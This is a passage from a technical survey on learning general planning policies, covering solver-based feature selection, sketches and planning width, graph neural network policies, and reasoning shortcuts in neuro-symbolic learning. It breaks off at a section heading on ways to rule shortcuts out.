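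The complexity of a feature is the number of symbols in its definition. The feature n has complexity 4, with these symbols: "some", "any number of steps", `on` and x. Francès and colleagues generate every feature up to complexity 8 and drop any that has the same values as a simpler one in all the training states. This leaves between 188 and 1,896 candidates in most domains. For Delivery they raised the limit to 9, because no policy could be built from the smaller pool.

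### Choosing features with a solver

The program then lists every state and every possible move in one to three small training instances. A solver decides which features to select and which moves to label as good, subject to five constraints:

- Every state that isn't a goal or a dead end has at least one good move.
- Each state gets a number between its true distance to the goal and twice that distance, and a good move always leads to a lower number. Good moves therefore can't form a loop.
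- No good move leads to a dead end.
- The selected features distinguish goal states from all others.
- If one move is good and another isn't, at least one selected feature distinguishes them, for instance by falling in the good move and staying the same in the bad one.

The solver looks for the solution whose features have the lowest total complexity. The program derives the rules from the good moves. When the robot picks up block A in the example above, H changes from false to true and n decreases from 3 to 2. To get the pick rule, the program replaces the exact values of n with whether n is zero and whether it increases or decreases.

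The solver doesn't need example plans. Francès and colleagues see this as an advantage, because a teacher's plans may not follow any policy that the features can express. Allowing up to twice the shortest distance also helps, because many domains have no compact policy that always takes the shortest route.

They proved that the constraints have a solution exactly when some policy over the candidate features solves the training instances from every state that isn't a dead end. If such a policy exists, the solver will find one, given enough time.

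| Problem class | Training data | Moves | Candidate features | Selected features | Rules | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear block x | one instance, 5 blocks | 1,161 | 532 | 3 | 3 | 6 s |
| Gripper | one instance, 4 balls | 1,140 | 835 | 3 | 4 | 2 s |
| Visit every cell of a grid | one 3 by 3 grid | 2,396 | 188 | 2 | 1 | 3 s |
| Blocksworld, any arrangement | 5 blocks | 4,275 | 1,896 | 3 | 1 | 80 s |
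| Delivery | two 4 by 4 grids | 42,473 | 1,373 | 4 | 6 | 51 min |

The learned Delivery policy uses the same four features as the hand-written one: whether the robot is empty, the number of undelivered packages, and the distances to the nearest package and to the target. It has six rules instead of four because the program writes out the combinations of zero and positive values separately. For clearing a block x, the solver chose a third feature, "x is clear". H and n alone can't identify the goal, because n is also 0 when the gripper holds x.

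The policies worked on problems much larger than the ones they were trained on. The Blocksworld policy, trained on five blocks, solved all 100 test problems with 10 to 30 blocks. Francès and colleagues also argued by hand that each of the nine policies they learned is correct for every instance. For Delivery, they list four numbers in order of priority: the number of undelivered packages, 1 if the robot is empty and 0 if not, the distance to the nearest package if it is empty, and the distance to the target if it isn't. Every move the policy allows lowers one of these numbers without raising any before it, so the policy can't run forever.

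Unlike a success rate, such a proof covers grids that nobody will test. But people had to find the proofs, one domain at a time. They also chose the training instances, which had to be large enough to rule out false patterns and small enough for the program to list every state.

### Why a policy can be certain to stop

The solver's constraint against loops covers only the training instances, but the form of the rules can sometimes rule out loops on every instance, whatever the features stand for. In the clear(x) policy, every move changes H, and H can become true only if n falls. No rule raises n, so n can fall only a limited number of times, and the policy has to stop.

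If the put-aside rule were instead {H} ↦ {¬H, n?}, the robot could pick up A, put it back on the tower, and repeat this forever.

In *Learning General Policies From Examples*, Bonet and Geffner (2025) turn this argument into a general test. They call a feature monotone if no rule can raise it or no rule can lower it. In any instance a feature has a smallest and a largest possible value, so a monotone feature changes only a finite number of times. A feature f is monotone given another feature g if the rules that leave g unchanged can move f in only one direction. The test checks this separately for g = 0 and g > 0. The policy passes if every rule changes at least one feature and the features can be ordered so that each is either monotone or monotone given an earlier one.

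The Delivery policy passes with the order u, H, p, t:

- No rule raises u, so it is monotone.
- Only the drop rule makes H false, and it also lowers u. Between two deliveries, H can therefore only become true.
- While H stays the same, p can only fall.
- While p stays the same, t can only fall.

Each feature can thus change only finitely many times, and the policy stops on every grid. An older test, Sieve, recognizes more of the policies that are guaranteed to stop, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of features. The newer test runs in polynomial time, and a learning algorithm can apply it while choosing features.

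A policy that always terminates may still stop in a state that isn't a goal. The termination test doesn't show that the policy is closed or safe, so a learner has to check those properties on examples, and a person has to prove them.

### Learning from example plans

The solver method needs the complete state graph of every training instance. Earlier experiments with it used at most about 2,000 features and 6,000 states. To go further, Bonet and Geffner gave up choosing the good moves and the features together:

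1. An ordinary planner solves a training instance, and the moves in its plan become the first good moves.
2. An algorithm named GENEX selects features that meet a list of requirements. For each good move, some selected feature must change. For each pair of a good and a bad move, some selected feature must change differently. For each pair of a goal state and another state, some selected feature must distinguish them.
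3. The program reads the rules off the good moves and runs the resulting policy on the instance.
4. If the policy gets stuck, the planner supplies a good move for that state. If the policy reaches a dead end, the program marks the last move as bad. In both cases it returns to step 2.
5. Once the policy works there, the program tests it on the other training instances and continues with one that fails.

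Each requirement is a set of features from which GENEX must select at least one, so step 2 is a hitting set problem. GENEX solves it greedily, repeatedly adding the feature that satisfies the most unmet requirements relative to its complexity, along with any features required for the monotonicity argument. Every policy GENEX returns is therefore certain to terminate.

This method can handle hundreds of thousands of candidate features and training instances with millions of states, because it uses only the states along the plans. However, it can miss a policy that exists, since the planner's moves may not fit any simple policy.

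Bonet and Geffner tried it on 34 problem classes and found policies for 20. For 14 of these, a single plan, sometimes with a few extra moves from the planner, was enough. (Their 2026 tutorial adds the 3-puzzle, which makes 21 successes.) They then tested most of the policies on much larger instances:

| Problem class | Candidate features | Good moves used | Selected features | Rules | Time | Larger instances solved |
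|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear block x | 13,579 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 10 s | 100% |
| Delivery | 13,904 | 23 | 4 | 5 | 2.3 min | 100% |
| Childsnack (serving sandwiches) | 2,900 | 15 | 6 | 8 | 36 s | 42% |
| Logistics, one package | 225,518 | 56 | 7 | 16 | 4.5 h | 100% |
| Blocksworld with a gripper | 100,897 | 81 | 7 | 24 | 3.6 h | 100% |
| Sokoban, one box, 7 by 7 | 115,214 | 94 | 15 | 50 | 7.8 h | not tested |

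The Sokoban policy needs 50 rules to solve eight small instances, and Bonet and Geffner call it highly overfitted. The failure in Childsnack is less obvious because the policy is short and solved every training instance, but it failed on most of the larger ones.

The 14 problem classes without a policy had two causes of failure:

| Cause | Problem classes |
|---|---|
| The planner made a useful move that changed none of the candidate features | Logistics, Driverlog, Depot, Rovers, TPP, Hiking, Tetris, Tidybot, Barman with one cocktail, Zenotravel with one person, the 8-puzzle with two tiles |
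| No result after 12 hours | Freecell, Satellite, Blocksworld without a gripper |

If a move changes no feature, no rule can recommend it. Bonet and Geffner think that generating longer features wouldn't help in most of these cases, because the grammar can express only what first-order logic with two variables and counting can, a limit it shares with standard graph neural networks. But the failure on Blocksworld without a gripper comes from the search rather than the grammar, since the older solver method had found a one-rule policy for a similar version.

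When a useful move changes none of the candidate features, the program reports the move. A person can then ask which property of the state the move improves and whether the grammar can express that property.

### Sketches: rules that name subgoals

In the larger tests, some policies occasionally reached a state where no single move fitted a rule. This happened in Childsnack, in Blocksworld with a gripper, and in sliding-tile puzzles of 4 by 4 and above, where training had used 3 by 3 boards. In such states, the program searched for a short sequence of moves whose overall effect fitted a rule.

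*General Policies, Serializations, and Planning Width* (2020) had already made this idea into a language. A sketch has the same rules as a policy, but the agent may take several moves to bring about the effects. Each rule therefore defines a subgoal and leaves the steps to a planner. For Delivery, a sketch can consist of one rule:

{u > 0} ↦ {u↓}

This means "deliver a package". The planner searches from the current state until u decreases, then repeats this from the new state until it reaches the goal.

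A sketch is useful only if its subgoals are easy to reach, and planning width measures how easy they are. Width comes from a simple search method, IW(k), which explores states in order of their distance from the start and discards any state that doesn't make some combination of at most k atoms true for the first time. With N atoms, IW(k) expands at most Nᵏ states.

The width of a problem is the smallest k for which there is a chain of atom sets, each with at most k atoms, that meets three conditions. The first set is true at the start. Any shortest plan for a set can be extended by one action into a shortest plan for the next set. Any shortest plan for the last set is a shortest plan for the problem. The search algorithm IW(k) always finds a shortest plan if the width is at most k. A problem that one action can solve has width 0 by definition.

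Clearing block x has width 1. In the example above, the chain is `clear(A)`, `hold(A)`, `ontable(A)`, `hold(B)`, `ontable(B)`, `hold(C)`. Delivering one package has width 2. IW(1) fails because, by the time the robot picks up the package, the search has already reached all the nearby cells with the robot empty-handed. When the robot carries the package to a neighbouring cell c, the atom `robot-at(c)` is not new, so IW(1) discards the state. IW(2) keeps it because the pair `hold(package1)` and `robot-at(c)` is new.

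Delivery with any number of packages and Blocksworld both have unbounded width. Bonet and Geffner argue that if Blocksworld's width were at most some fixed k, IW(k) would find its shortest plans in polynomial time, but finding them is NP-hard.

The one-rule sketch avoids this by splitting the problem into deliveries of width 2. With ten packages on a 10 by 10 grid, there are 1,111 atoms that can change. Each search therefore expands at most about 1.2 million states, and ten searches expand 12 million, compared with about 10²² states in total. Adding a feature reduces the work further:

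- Get hold of a package: {¬H} ↦ {H}
- Deliver it: {H, u > 0} ↦ {¬H, u↓}

Both subgoals have width 1, so each search expands at most 1,111 states, and the 20 searches together expand at most about 22,000. The four-rule policy is a sketch of width 0, in which every subgoal is one move away. Extra rules don't always help. For example, a rule for only approaching the nearest package leaves picking it up and delivering it as a subproblem of width 2.

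### Learning sketches

*Expressing and Exploiting the Common Subgoal Structure of Classical Planning Domains* (2021) presents handwritten sketches for standard benchmarks. *Learning Sketches for Decomposing Planning Problems into Subproblems of Bounded Width* (Drexler, Seipp and Geffner, 2022) uses a solver to learn them. The user supplies the domain, some small instances and a maximum width. The solver looks for the simplest sketch whose subgoals all stay within that width and never form a cycle.

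The method found sketches of width 1 for all nine domains it was tried on. When the width was set to 0, which means learning a complete policy, it ran out of time or memory in three of them, including Delivery. At width 1, it learned a two-rule sketch for Delivery in about nine minutes from a single instance with 96 states. Learning to find only the subgoals is evidently easier than learning to choose every move.

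Drexler and colleagues compared the width-1 sketches with two strong general-purpose planners, LAMA and Dual-BFWS, on 30 large instances per domain:

| Domain | Rules in the sketch | Solved with the sketch | Solved by LAMA | Solved by Dual-BFWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 2 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Visitall | 1 | 30 | 29 | 25 |
| Childsnack | 5 | 30 | 9 | 5 |
| Spanner | 1 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

In Spanner, a worker walks down a one-way corridor and needs spanners at the far end, so leaving too many behind makes the problem unsolvable. In the five other domains, all three methods solved every problem. The sketches' plans were about half as long as the planners' in Childsnack, Spanner and Visitall, but about three times as long in Gripper, where the robot carried one ball at a time although it could carry two.

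Drexler and colleagues proved that the width bounds of several learned sketches, including the one for Childsnack, hold on every instance of their domains. The solver took 63 hours to find the Childsnack sketch, and the method still has to list every state of its training instances. It also can't work in domains where finding a plan, even a suboptimal one, is intractable, because a sketch of bounded width would make planning tractable.

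Sketches can also form a hierarchy. Geffner (2023), in *Learning general policies and sketches*, shows one for Delivery in which "deliver a package" splits into "get hold of one" and "take it to the target", and these split into the four rules of the full policy. The width decreases at each level, down to 0.

Moose, a 2026 program that Geffner and Bonet describe, learns reusable rules by solving each goal atom separately on a few training problems and working backwards through each plan to find the facts it depended on. It then replaces the objects with variables to get a rule that maps a partial state and a goal to a sequence of actions. Moose is guaranteed to find a correct program if the agent can achieve the goals one at a time in any order, without undoing earlier ones, and each within a fixed number of steps. Delivery meets every condition except the last, because the distance to a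 package grows with the grid.

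## Learning general policies with graph neural networks

The rule learners choose from a pool of candidate features that grows exponentially with the length of the definitions it includes. One earlier method, which learned formulas for the distance to the goal, failed in Logistics and Blocksworld because the formulas seem to need features of 22 and 49 symbols. Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2022), in *Learning Generalized Policies Without Supervision Using GNNs*, avoid the pool by training a graph neural network that learns its own features. By their standard, the learned policy should solve close to 100% of larger problems, or they should be able to explain in logical terms why it doesn't.

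### How the network reads a state

The network keeps one vector for every object. In the Delivery state from the first section, that makes 18 vectors, one for each of the 16 cells and the two packages. The network also reads the goal as a set of atoms with a separate predicate, such as `at-goal(package1, cell16)`.

In each layer, every true atom sends a message to each object it mentions. For an atom q = p(o₁, …, o_m), the message to its j-th object is

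m_{q,oⱼ} = [MLP_p(f_i(o₁), …, f_i(o_m))]ⱼ,

where f_i(o) is the vector of object o after i layers and MLP_p is a small ordinary network that belongs to the predicate p. So `at(package1, cell3)` combines the vectors of package 1 and cell 3 and sends one message to each. Every object then updates its vector:

f_{i+1}(o) = MLP_U(f_i(o), agg{m_{q,o}}).

Here agg merges all the messages an object receives, for example by taking the largest value in each position. After the last layer L, the network adds up the objects' vectors and computes one number for the whole state:

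V(s) = MLP₂(Σ_o MLP₁(f_L(o))).

All `at` atoms share the same MLP_p, just as all packages share the same `pick` schema, so a trained network accepts any number of packages. To choose a move, a program uses the action schemas to list every next state and picks the one with the lowest V. The network therefore replaces the policy, but a person still supplies the action model.

### Two losses

If V(s) equals V\*(s), the length of the shortest plan from s, then always moving to the lowest value gives a shortest plan. The loss for learning such an optimal policy is

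Loss(s) = |V\*(s) − V(s)|.

*Learning General Optimal Policies with Graph Neural Networks* (Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner, 2021) used this loss on 11 tasks, nearly all with a single goal atom, such as clearing one block. The networks solved all 306 test problems, which had more objects than the training problems, and found a shortest plan for 300 of them.

With larger goals, shortest plans are often NP-hard to find, so no network of reasonable size is likely to compute V\* on every instance. A good policy may still exist, and the second loss accepts any value function that leads to the goal:

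Loss′(s) = max{0, 1 + min_{s′} V(s′) − V(s)}, where s′ ranges over the possible next states.

The loss is zero if some move lowers the value V by at least 1. Suppose the goal is to clear block x and end with an empty gripper, n blocks stand on x, and H is 1 if the gripper holds a block and 0 otherwise. The true distance is 2n + H. The function 3n + H does not equal this distance, but it also falls by at least 1 with every correct move, so its loss is zero. Ståhlberg and colleagues add terms that keep V between the shortest distance V\* and 2V\*, so their method needs V\* for the small training instances, despite "without supervision" in the title.

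They also tried a stricter loss that only the true distances can bring to zero. In Blocksworld, the resulting policy solved none of the 20 test problems, while the policy trained with the looser loss solved all of them. The looser loss gave these results:

| Domain | Test problems | Solved when the policy may not revisit a state | Solved by the policy alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 20 | 20 | 20 |
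| Delivery | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Gripper | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Miconic (a lift serving passengers) | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Visitall | 14 | 14 | 11 |
| Spanner, with backward moves allowed | 41 | 30 | 24 |
| Reward (collecting items in a grid with obstacles) | 15 | 11 | 3 |
| Logistics | 28 | 17 | 0 |
| All | 269 | 243 | 209 |

The total of 243 looks better than it should because 120 of the problems come from Miconic. Where the researchers could compute the shortest plans, the plans found were at most about 4% longer, except in Logistics and Reward.

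### Why Logistics needs a third variable

Pablo Barceló and colleagues showed in 2020 that the expressive power of graph neural networks is closely tied to a small part of first-order logic. Formulas in this part may use only two variables, x and y, but can include counting conditions such as "at least five objects y such that …". If two states satisfy the same formulas of this kind, the networks described above must give them the same value, provided that all objects start with the same vector.

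A formula with only two variables can express more than one might expect because it can reuse them. For example, "a package lies two steps from cell x" can be written as "there is a y next to x, and there is an x next to y that contains a package." The second x overwrites the first, but the formula no longer needs the original cell. Each layer of the network similarly passes information one step further.

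In Logistics, trucks move packages within a city and planes move them between airports. Suppose there are two cities, each with an airport and a house, and a truck and a plane wait at each airport. Package 1 has to go to the house in city 1, and package 2 to the house in city 2. Compare two states:

| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Package 1 | airport of city 1 | airport of city 2 |
| Package 2 | airport of city 2 | airport of city 1 |
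| Shortest plan | 6 actions | 12 actions |

In state A, each package needs only a truck ride (load, drive, unload). In state B, each needs a flight first. But every object has the same surroundings in both states. Each package is at an airport with a truck and a plane, each has a house as its destination, and each city contains one airport with a package and one destination house. The network therefore computes the same vectors and the same value for A and B whatever its weights are, so at least one value is wrong by three actions or more.

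To tell the states apart, a formula has to express that a package's current city is also the city of its destination. This takes three variables, because the formula must still refer to the package p while relating p's location l to the city c. Logicians call this step the composition of two relations, here "p is at l" and "l is in c".

Ståhlberg and colleagues gave half of each object's starting vector random values, which can break such ties, but this didn't solve the problem in Logistics. They then added four composed relations to the input, as described in the section on known semantics, including the city where each package is and the city where it has to go. When the policy could not revisit states, coverage rose from 17 to all 28 problems, but on the 17 problems where the researchers could compute the shortest plans, the policy's plans were more than five times as long. Without that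 rule, coverage rose only from 0 to 4. One reason may be that the network processes each atom separately. In the example, it would receive one atom for the package's current city and another for its destination city, but still couldn't check that both name the same city.

Ståhlberg and colleagues had tested this kind of diagnosis directly in 2021. The six problems that the networks solved with longer plans than necessary were all in Rovers, where vehicles explore a planet and each has its own map of passable routes. The researchers suspected that the maps were the cause, since "rover r can go from x to y" involves three objects. They built a simpler domain with robot vacuum cleaners and 20 test problems in each of three versions. When each robot had its own map, the network solved one problem optimally, and limiting the number of robots to five raised this only to four. When all robots shared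 one map, it solved all 20.

### Distances longer than the network is deep

The failures in Reward and Spanner have a different cause. Each layer passes information one step along, so a network with 30 layers can't measure a distance of more than 30 steps. Some Spanner tests had corridors of about 100 locations, and some Reward tests had grids of 25 by 25.

In Spanner, a derived relation removes the problem. For every location, Ståhlberg and colleagues added one atom for each location further down the corridor. A location's distance to the end is then its number of added atoms, which the network can count in a single layer. On 36 shorter corridors, a 10-layer network without the new atoms solved 12 problems. With the atoms, a 5-layer network solved 31 and a 2-layer network solved all 36. However, a corridor of 100 locations can need up to 10,000 extra atoms.

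### Vectors for pairs of objects

In these repairs, a person worked out which relation was missing. *Learning More Expressive General Policies for Classical Planning Domains* (Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner, 2024) automates this step when the missing relation is a composition of other relations. Its relational network, R-GNN[t], is the same as before, except that it keeps a vector for every pair of objects instead of every object. An atom `at(p, l)` sends messages to the pairs (p, p), (p, l), (l, p) and (l, l).

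The input also contains new atoms of the form

△((o, o′), (o′, o″), (o, o″)),

which let the first two pairs inform the third. With t = 1, the program adds such an atom whenever o and o′ appear together in some atom of the state or goal, and o′ and o″ do too. In the Logistics example, the pair (package 1, city 1) hears from (package 1, airport 1) and (airport 1, city 1) that the package is in the city, and from the pairs involving the house that it belongs there. In state A, both messages reach the same pair. In state B, they reach different pairs, so the network can tell the states apart. Larger values of t allow longer chains of relations, but Ståhlberg and colleagues saw no benefit from them in their domains.

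The standard way to get the full power of three variables is to keep a vector for every triple of objects. With 50 objects, this takes 125,000 vectors, compared with 2,500 for pairs, and message-passing time grows with the fourth power of the number of objects. The new design generally needs only quadratic time for small t.

| Domain | One vector per object | Pairs only (t = 0) | Pairs and selected compositions (t = 1) | Pairs and all compositions |
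|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics | 10 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Grid (keys and locked doors) | 9 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Rovers | 9 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| Visitall, with cells given by coordinates | 5 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Gripper | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 | 11 of 18 | 18 of 18 |

Using pairs alone did not help in Logistics, as the logical analysis predicts, because the network also needs the compositions. Two variables are enough for Gripper, where the extra messages slowed training so much that the network may not have finished learning.

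More expressive power did not reliably improve results. The version with all compositions can represent everything the t = 1 version can, yet it solved fewer Logistics problems. An Edge Transformer, a network with the full power of three-variable logic, solved none of the 20 problems. Ståhlberg and colleagues suspect the cause is its softmax attention, whose outputs change in size with the number of objects. In the 2021 experiments, replacing the maximum in agg with a sum cut the number of solved problems from 306 to 270. The theory doesn't explain that drop either, since it can show that a network must fail but not that training will succeed.

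### Learning by reinforcement

Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2025), in *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods*, train the same kind of network with an actor-critic method, a standard form of reinforcement learning. One output, the actor, gives a probability for each possible next state by comparing the objects' vectors before and after the move. The other, the critic, estimates the number of steps left, V(s). After a sampled move from s to s′, the program computes

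δ = 1 + γV(s′) − V(s),

where γ is a discount factor just below 1. If δ is positive, the move left the agent further from the goal than the critic expected, and training makes the move less likely. If δ is negative, training makes it more likely. The critic changes too, to bring δ closer to 0.

The learned policies solved all or nearly all the test problems in six of ten domains. Logistics was again among the failures. In one version the policy solved 17 of 22 problems, but its plans were 77 times as long as the shortest. Adding an atom that directly represents whether a package is in the right city helped raise coverage to 91%. Because finding shortest plans in Logistics is NP-hard, the researchers then changed the objective from short plans to reaching the goal without entering a loop. The policy now solved every problem, with plans only 11% longer than the shortest.

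Ståhlberg and colleagues concluded that the policy failed on Spanner because training had sampled too few dead ends. The network could in principle have learned to avoid them, since logic with two variables is enough to recognize them. When the researchers replaced the critic's estimates with exact values, which is possible only for small instances, the policy solved all 22 problems.

### Letting the network choose among longer jumps

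A short search can also do part of the network's work. In *Efficient Lookahead Encoding and Abstracted Width for Learning General Policies*, Aichmüller, Ståhlberg and colleagues (2026) run IW(1) from the current state. This search keeps a state only if it makes some atom true for the first time. The network then chooses among all the states the search reached, and the agent jumps to the chosen one. In Delivery, one jump can achieve a whole subgoal of the two-rule sketch, such as picking up a package.

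In large problems even IW(1) reaches too many states, so the search uses a coarser test. The atom `at(package1, cell3)` counts as new only if, during the search, package 1 has not yet been in any cell or no package has yet been in cell 3. Atoms in the goal are exempt from this test. The network scores the whole search tree in one pass by treating each reached state as an extra object, linked to the atoms in which it differs from the current state.

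They tested it on 900 problems from the 2023 International Planning Competition:

| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Network choosing jumps | 668 |
| Distincter, a search that a neural network guides | 589 |
| LAMA, a classical planner | 586 |
| Network choosing single actions | 519 |

In Blocksworld, the network that chooses jumps was trained on at most 20 blocks and solved all 90 test problems, which had up to 488 blocks. It solved only 13 of 90 problems in Sokoban, where LAMA solved 44, and none in Floortile, which also has dead ends. The network's results are somewhat generous, because the researchers ran five saved networks per domain on the test problems and reported the best result.

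In a separate test on Logistics, the method solved 97 of 100 problems without any vectors for pairs, while the network choosing single actions solved 25. The search alone doesn't explain the improvement, because the same jumps solved no problems with an older way of encoding the reached states.

### Networks compared with learned rules

In Blocksworld, the 2022 network trained on instances with four to seven blocks. The researchers trained five networks per domain, for up to 12 hours each on a high-end graphics processor, and kept the best. The solver of Francès and colleagues needed only five blocks and 80 seconds for Blocksworld. But networks handle large training sets much better than the solver does, because gradient descent works through the training moves in batches.

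A set of rules is also easier to check, because it can be tested for termination and proved by hand. Nobody has an equivalent proof for the networks, and the ban on revisiting states, which accounts for 34 of the 243 problems solved in 2022, hides some of their errors. So 90 correct answers in Blocksworld are strong evidence about problems of that size, but they don't guarantee success on a tower of 1,000 blocks.

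The networks handle a wider range of domains than the learned rules. The rule learner GENEX found no policy for Logistics, Driverlog, Depot, Freecell or Satellite, while the jumping network of Aichmüller and colleagues solved at least 97% of its test problems in each of them. However, the test problems differ, and the network was combined with a search. Rules can also be combined with a search, by using sketches.

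Failures are easier to trace with rules, because GENEX reports any useful move it can't express. A network only outputs a wrong value, and researchers needed the theory of two-variable logic to find out that Logistics lacked a relation. The fix, as with rules, was to make the relation expressible.

DeepProbLog combines the two approaches differently, using a logic program to compute the answer from the network's outputs. Here the network makes every decision, and the formal language supplies its input, the possible moves, and a way to work out which failures more training can't fix. Ståhlberg and colleagues conclude that researchers needn't choose between symbolic models and deep learning, which they regard as a powerful new class of solver, a role close to the one Geffner gives it. But identifying the failures that training can't fix depends on atoms whose meaning is already known. For a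 network that takes camera images as input, researchers would first have to establish what its internal symbols stand for.

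## Do learned symbols mean what they are supposed to mean?

The semantics of STRIPS determines what follows from `at(package1, cell3)`, but nothing in the language connects that atom to a package on the floor. If a network produces the atoms from camera images, it has to learn that connection in training. Stevan Harnad named this the symbol grounding problem in 1990. A critic can accept all the results on learned schemas and still object that a planner whose symbols refer to the wrong things will do the wrong thing, however well it reasons.

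The most studied failure is the reasoning shortcut, as in the earlier example of a digit reader that swapped 0 and 1 without any loss. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research and defines the term exactly. Let g be the true symbols in an example, β the rule that computes the answer from symbols, and α the function that maps the true symbols to the ones the network reports. Then α is a reasoning shortcut if it changes some symbols and yet β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data.

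### Exclusive or and addition

Suppose a network reads images of 0 and 1, one at a time. The only label for a pair of images is the exclusive or of the two digits, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. A network that reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0 gets all four cases right:

| True digits | Exclusive or | Digits the network reports | Exclusive or of the report |
|---|---|---|---|
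| 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

A network that treats all images of a digit alike must read both digits correctly, swap them, call everything 0, or call everything 1. Calling everything 0 or everything 1 fails on pairs of different digits. Reading the digits correctly and swapping them both give zero loss, so the training data do not favor the correct reading. A network that swaps the digits misreads every image, and an addition program given its readings would output 2 for 0 + 0 and 0 for 1 + 1.

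Suppose each pair is instead labeled with its sum, and the digits run from 0 to 9. The network reads three images of the same digit d as r₁, r₂ and r₃. If the training data include pairs of equal digits, a network with no errors must satisfy r₁ + r₂ = 2d, r₁ + r₃ = 2d and r₂ + r₃ = 2d. Adding the first two equations and subtracting the third gives 2r₁ = 2d, so r₁ = d, and the same goes for r₂ and r₃. This argument fails for exclusive or, because the pairs 0, 0 and 1, 1 have the same label.

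Wang, Tsamoura and Roth proved a general version of this in 2023, as Marconato and colleagues report. Suppose each example has k images, and the rule gives a different answer for each digit when all k images show the same digit. Then the error on digits goes to zero as the error on answers does, but it may shrink only as fast as the kth root. With two images, 1% of wrong answers can accompany about 10% of wrong digits. The guarantee relies on pairs of equal digits, and a digit that makes up 10% of the images is paired with itself in only 1% of the pairs.

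The argument also requires the network to process each image separately. A network that takes both images as input at once can output the digits in the wrong order or, in an example from *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026), label every pair that adds up to 10 as 8 and 2.

### Counting the wrong readings

For a small task, we can count the shortcuts by listing every possible α, keeping those that give the right answer on all the training data, and subtracting one for the correct reading. Suppose the task is exclusive or, and a network looks at two binary images together. It can map each of the four true pairs to any of four reported pairs, which makes 4⁴ = 256 functions. To get the right answer, it must map (0, 0) and (1, 1) to pairs of equal digits, and the other two pairs to pairs of different digits. Each true pair then has two options, which leaves 2⁴ = 16 functions,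 of which 15 are shortcuts. If the same network reads each image separately, the only shortcut is swapping 0 and 1.

If M combinations of symbols share a label, a network that processes the whole input at once can map each combination to any of the M and still get the label right. The number of such mappings is Mᴹ, which grows very quickly with M. Nine pairs of digits add up to 8, so this label alone allows 9⁹, or about 390 million, mappings.

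More data of the same kind can't remove a shortcut that gives the right answer on every possible example. The swapped reader would still answer a million more exclusive-or pairs correctly, because flipping both digits never changes their exclusive or. Marconato and colleagues cite a theorem that generalizes this. If some label in the data fits more than one combination of symbols, and the network can represent any function, then some network answers every example correctly while its error on the symbols (measured by the log loss) is as large as we like. If the count of shortcuts is zero, however, a network that answers perfectly must also have the right symbols, provided that spreading probability over readings with different answers always makes its predictions worse. DeepProbLog and the semantic loss both meet this condition.

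Many shortcuts come from symmetries in the rules. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) gives an example with four symbols that stand for 0, 1, 2 and 3. The training data show only that the first and last add up to 3 and that the middle two add up to 3. Even if every symbol must have a different value, eight assignments fit, because we can swap the members of either pair or exchange the pairs. Labeling the second symbol leaves two. Takemura and colleagues proved that a set of rules with only one solution cannot allow any swap of two values, but that ruling out such swaps is not enough to guarantee a single solution. Suppose the digits are 0, 1 and 2, and the label is the first digit minus the second, modulo 3. Swapping any two values gives some wrong answers, but reading 0 as 1, 1 as 2 and 2 as 0 leaves every label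 the same, so this misreading is a shortcut.

Other shortcuts merge symbols and are not symmetries at all. A standard test called MNIST-Half uses the digits 0 to 4 and only four kinds of pairs:

| Pair in the training data | Sum | Correct reading | First shortcut | Second shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 + 1 | 0 + 1 | 0 + 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 5 | 2 + 3 | 3 + 2 | 4 + 1 |
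| 2 and 4 | 6 | 2 + 4 | 3 + 3 | 4 + 2 |

The first shortcut maps both 2 and 4 to 3, and the second maps both 1 and 3 to 1. Either one would give the wrong sum for a 3 and a 4. Adding a new kind of example, such as a single pair of 2s with the sum 4, eliminates both shortcuts. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) examines when symmetries account for the alternative solutions of a set of rules.

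Someone who writes the rules can look for shortcuts before training, but no known method is fast in the worst case. Takemura and colleagues proved that deciding whether a set of rules has exactly one solution is coNP-complete. They wrote one program that gives exact answers and another that adds constraints until only the intended reading is left. For larger tasks, a tool named countrss estimates the number of shortcuts. It assumes that the network handles objects separately, because the formula would otherwise be far too big.

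### What shortcuts do after training

Marconato and colleagues' main example uses BDD-OIA, a collection of dashcam images labelled with the right action. The car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network that classifies pedestrians as red lights still stops for them, but it gives a false reason for stopping. If the same network were reused in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance would drive on during emergencies even with pedestrians in the road.

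Formal verification fails in the same way. A proof that the car always stops when `pedestrian` is true doesn't show that it stops for pedestrians unless the network makes `pedestrian` true for them. More simply, a network can satisfy rules of the form "if P, then Q" by never reporting P, as *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) describes.

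A wrong reading can also stay harmless until the task changes. In one reinforcement learning task, the agent has to collect a pickaxe and a gem, in either order, and then go to a door. A network that confuses the two objects does just as well on this task, but would fail on a later one that needs only the gem. Elena Umili and colleagues found very large numbers of such shortcuts in the task descriptions this field commonly uses.

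Shortcuts don't reduce accuracy on familiar data, so ordinary accuracy scores don't reveal them. If a system computes its answers from the rules, those answers still follow the rules even when it has learned a shortcut. Someone who wants only accuracy on familiar data and answers that follow the rules can ignore the problem. Marconato and colleagues list many benchmarks on which standard training produced shortcuts, but they consider it difficult to say how often this happens in real applications.

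### Ways to rule shortcuts out, and their costs

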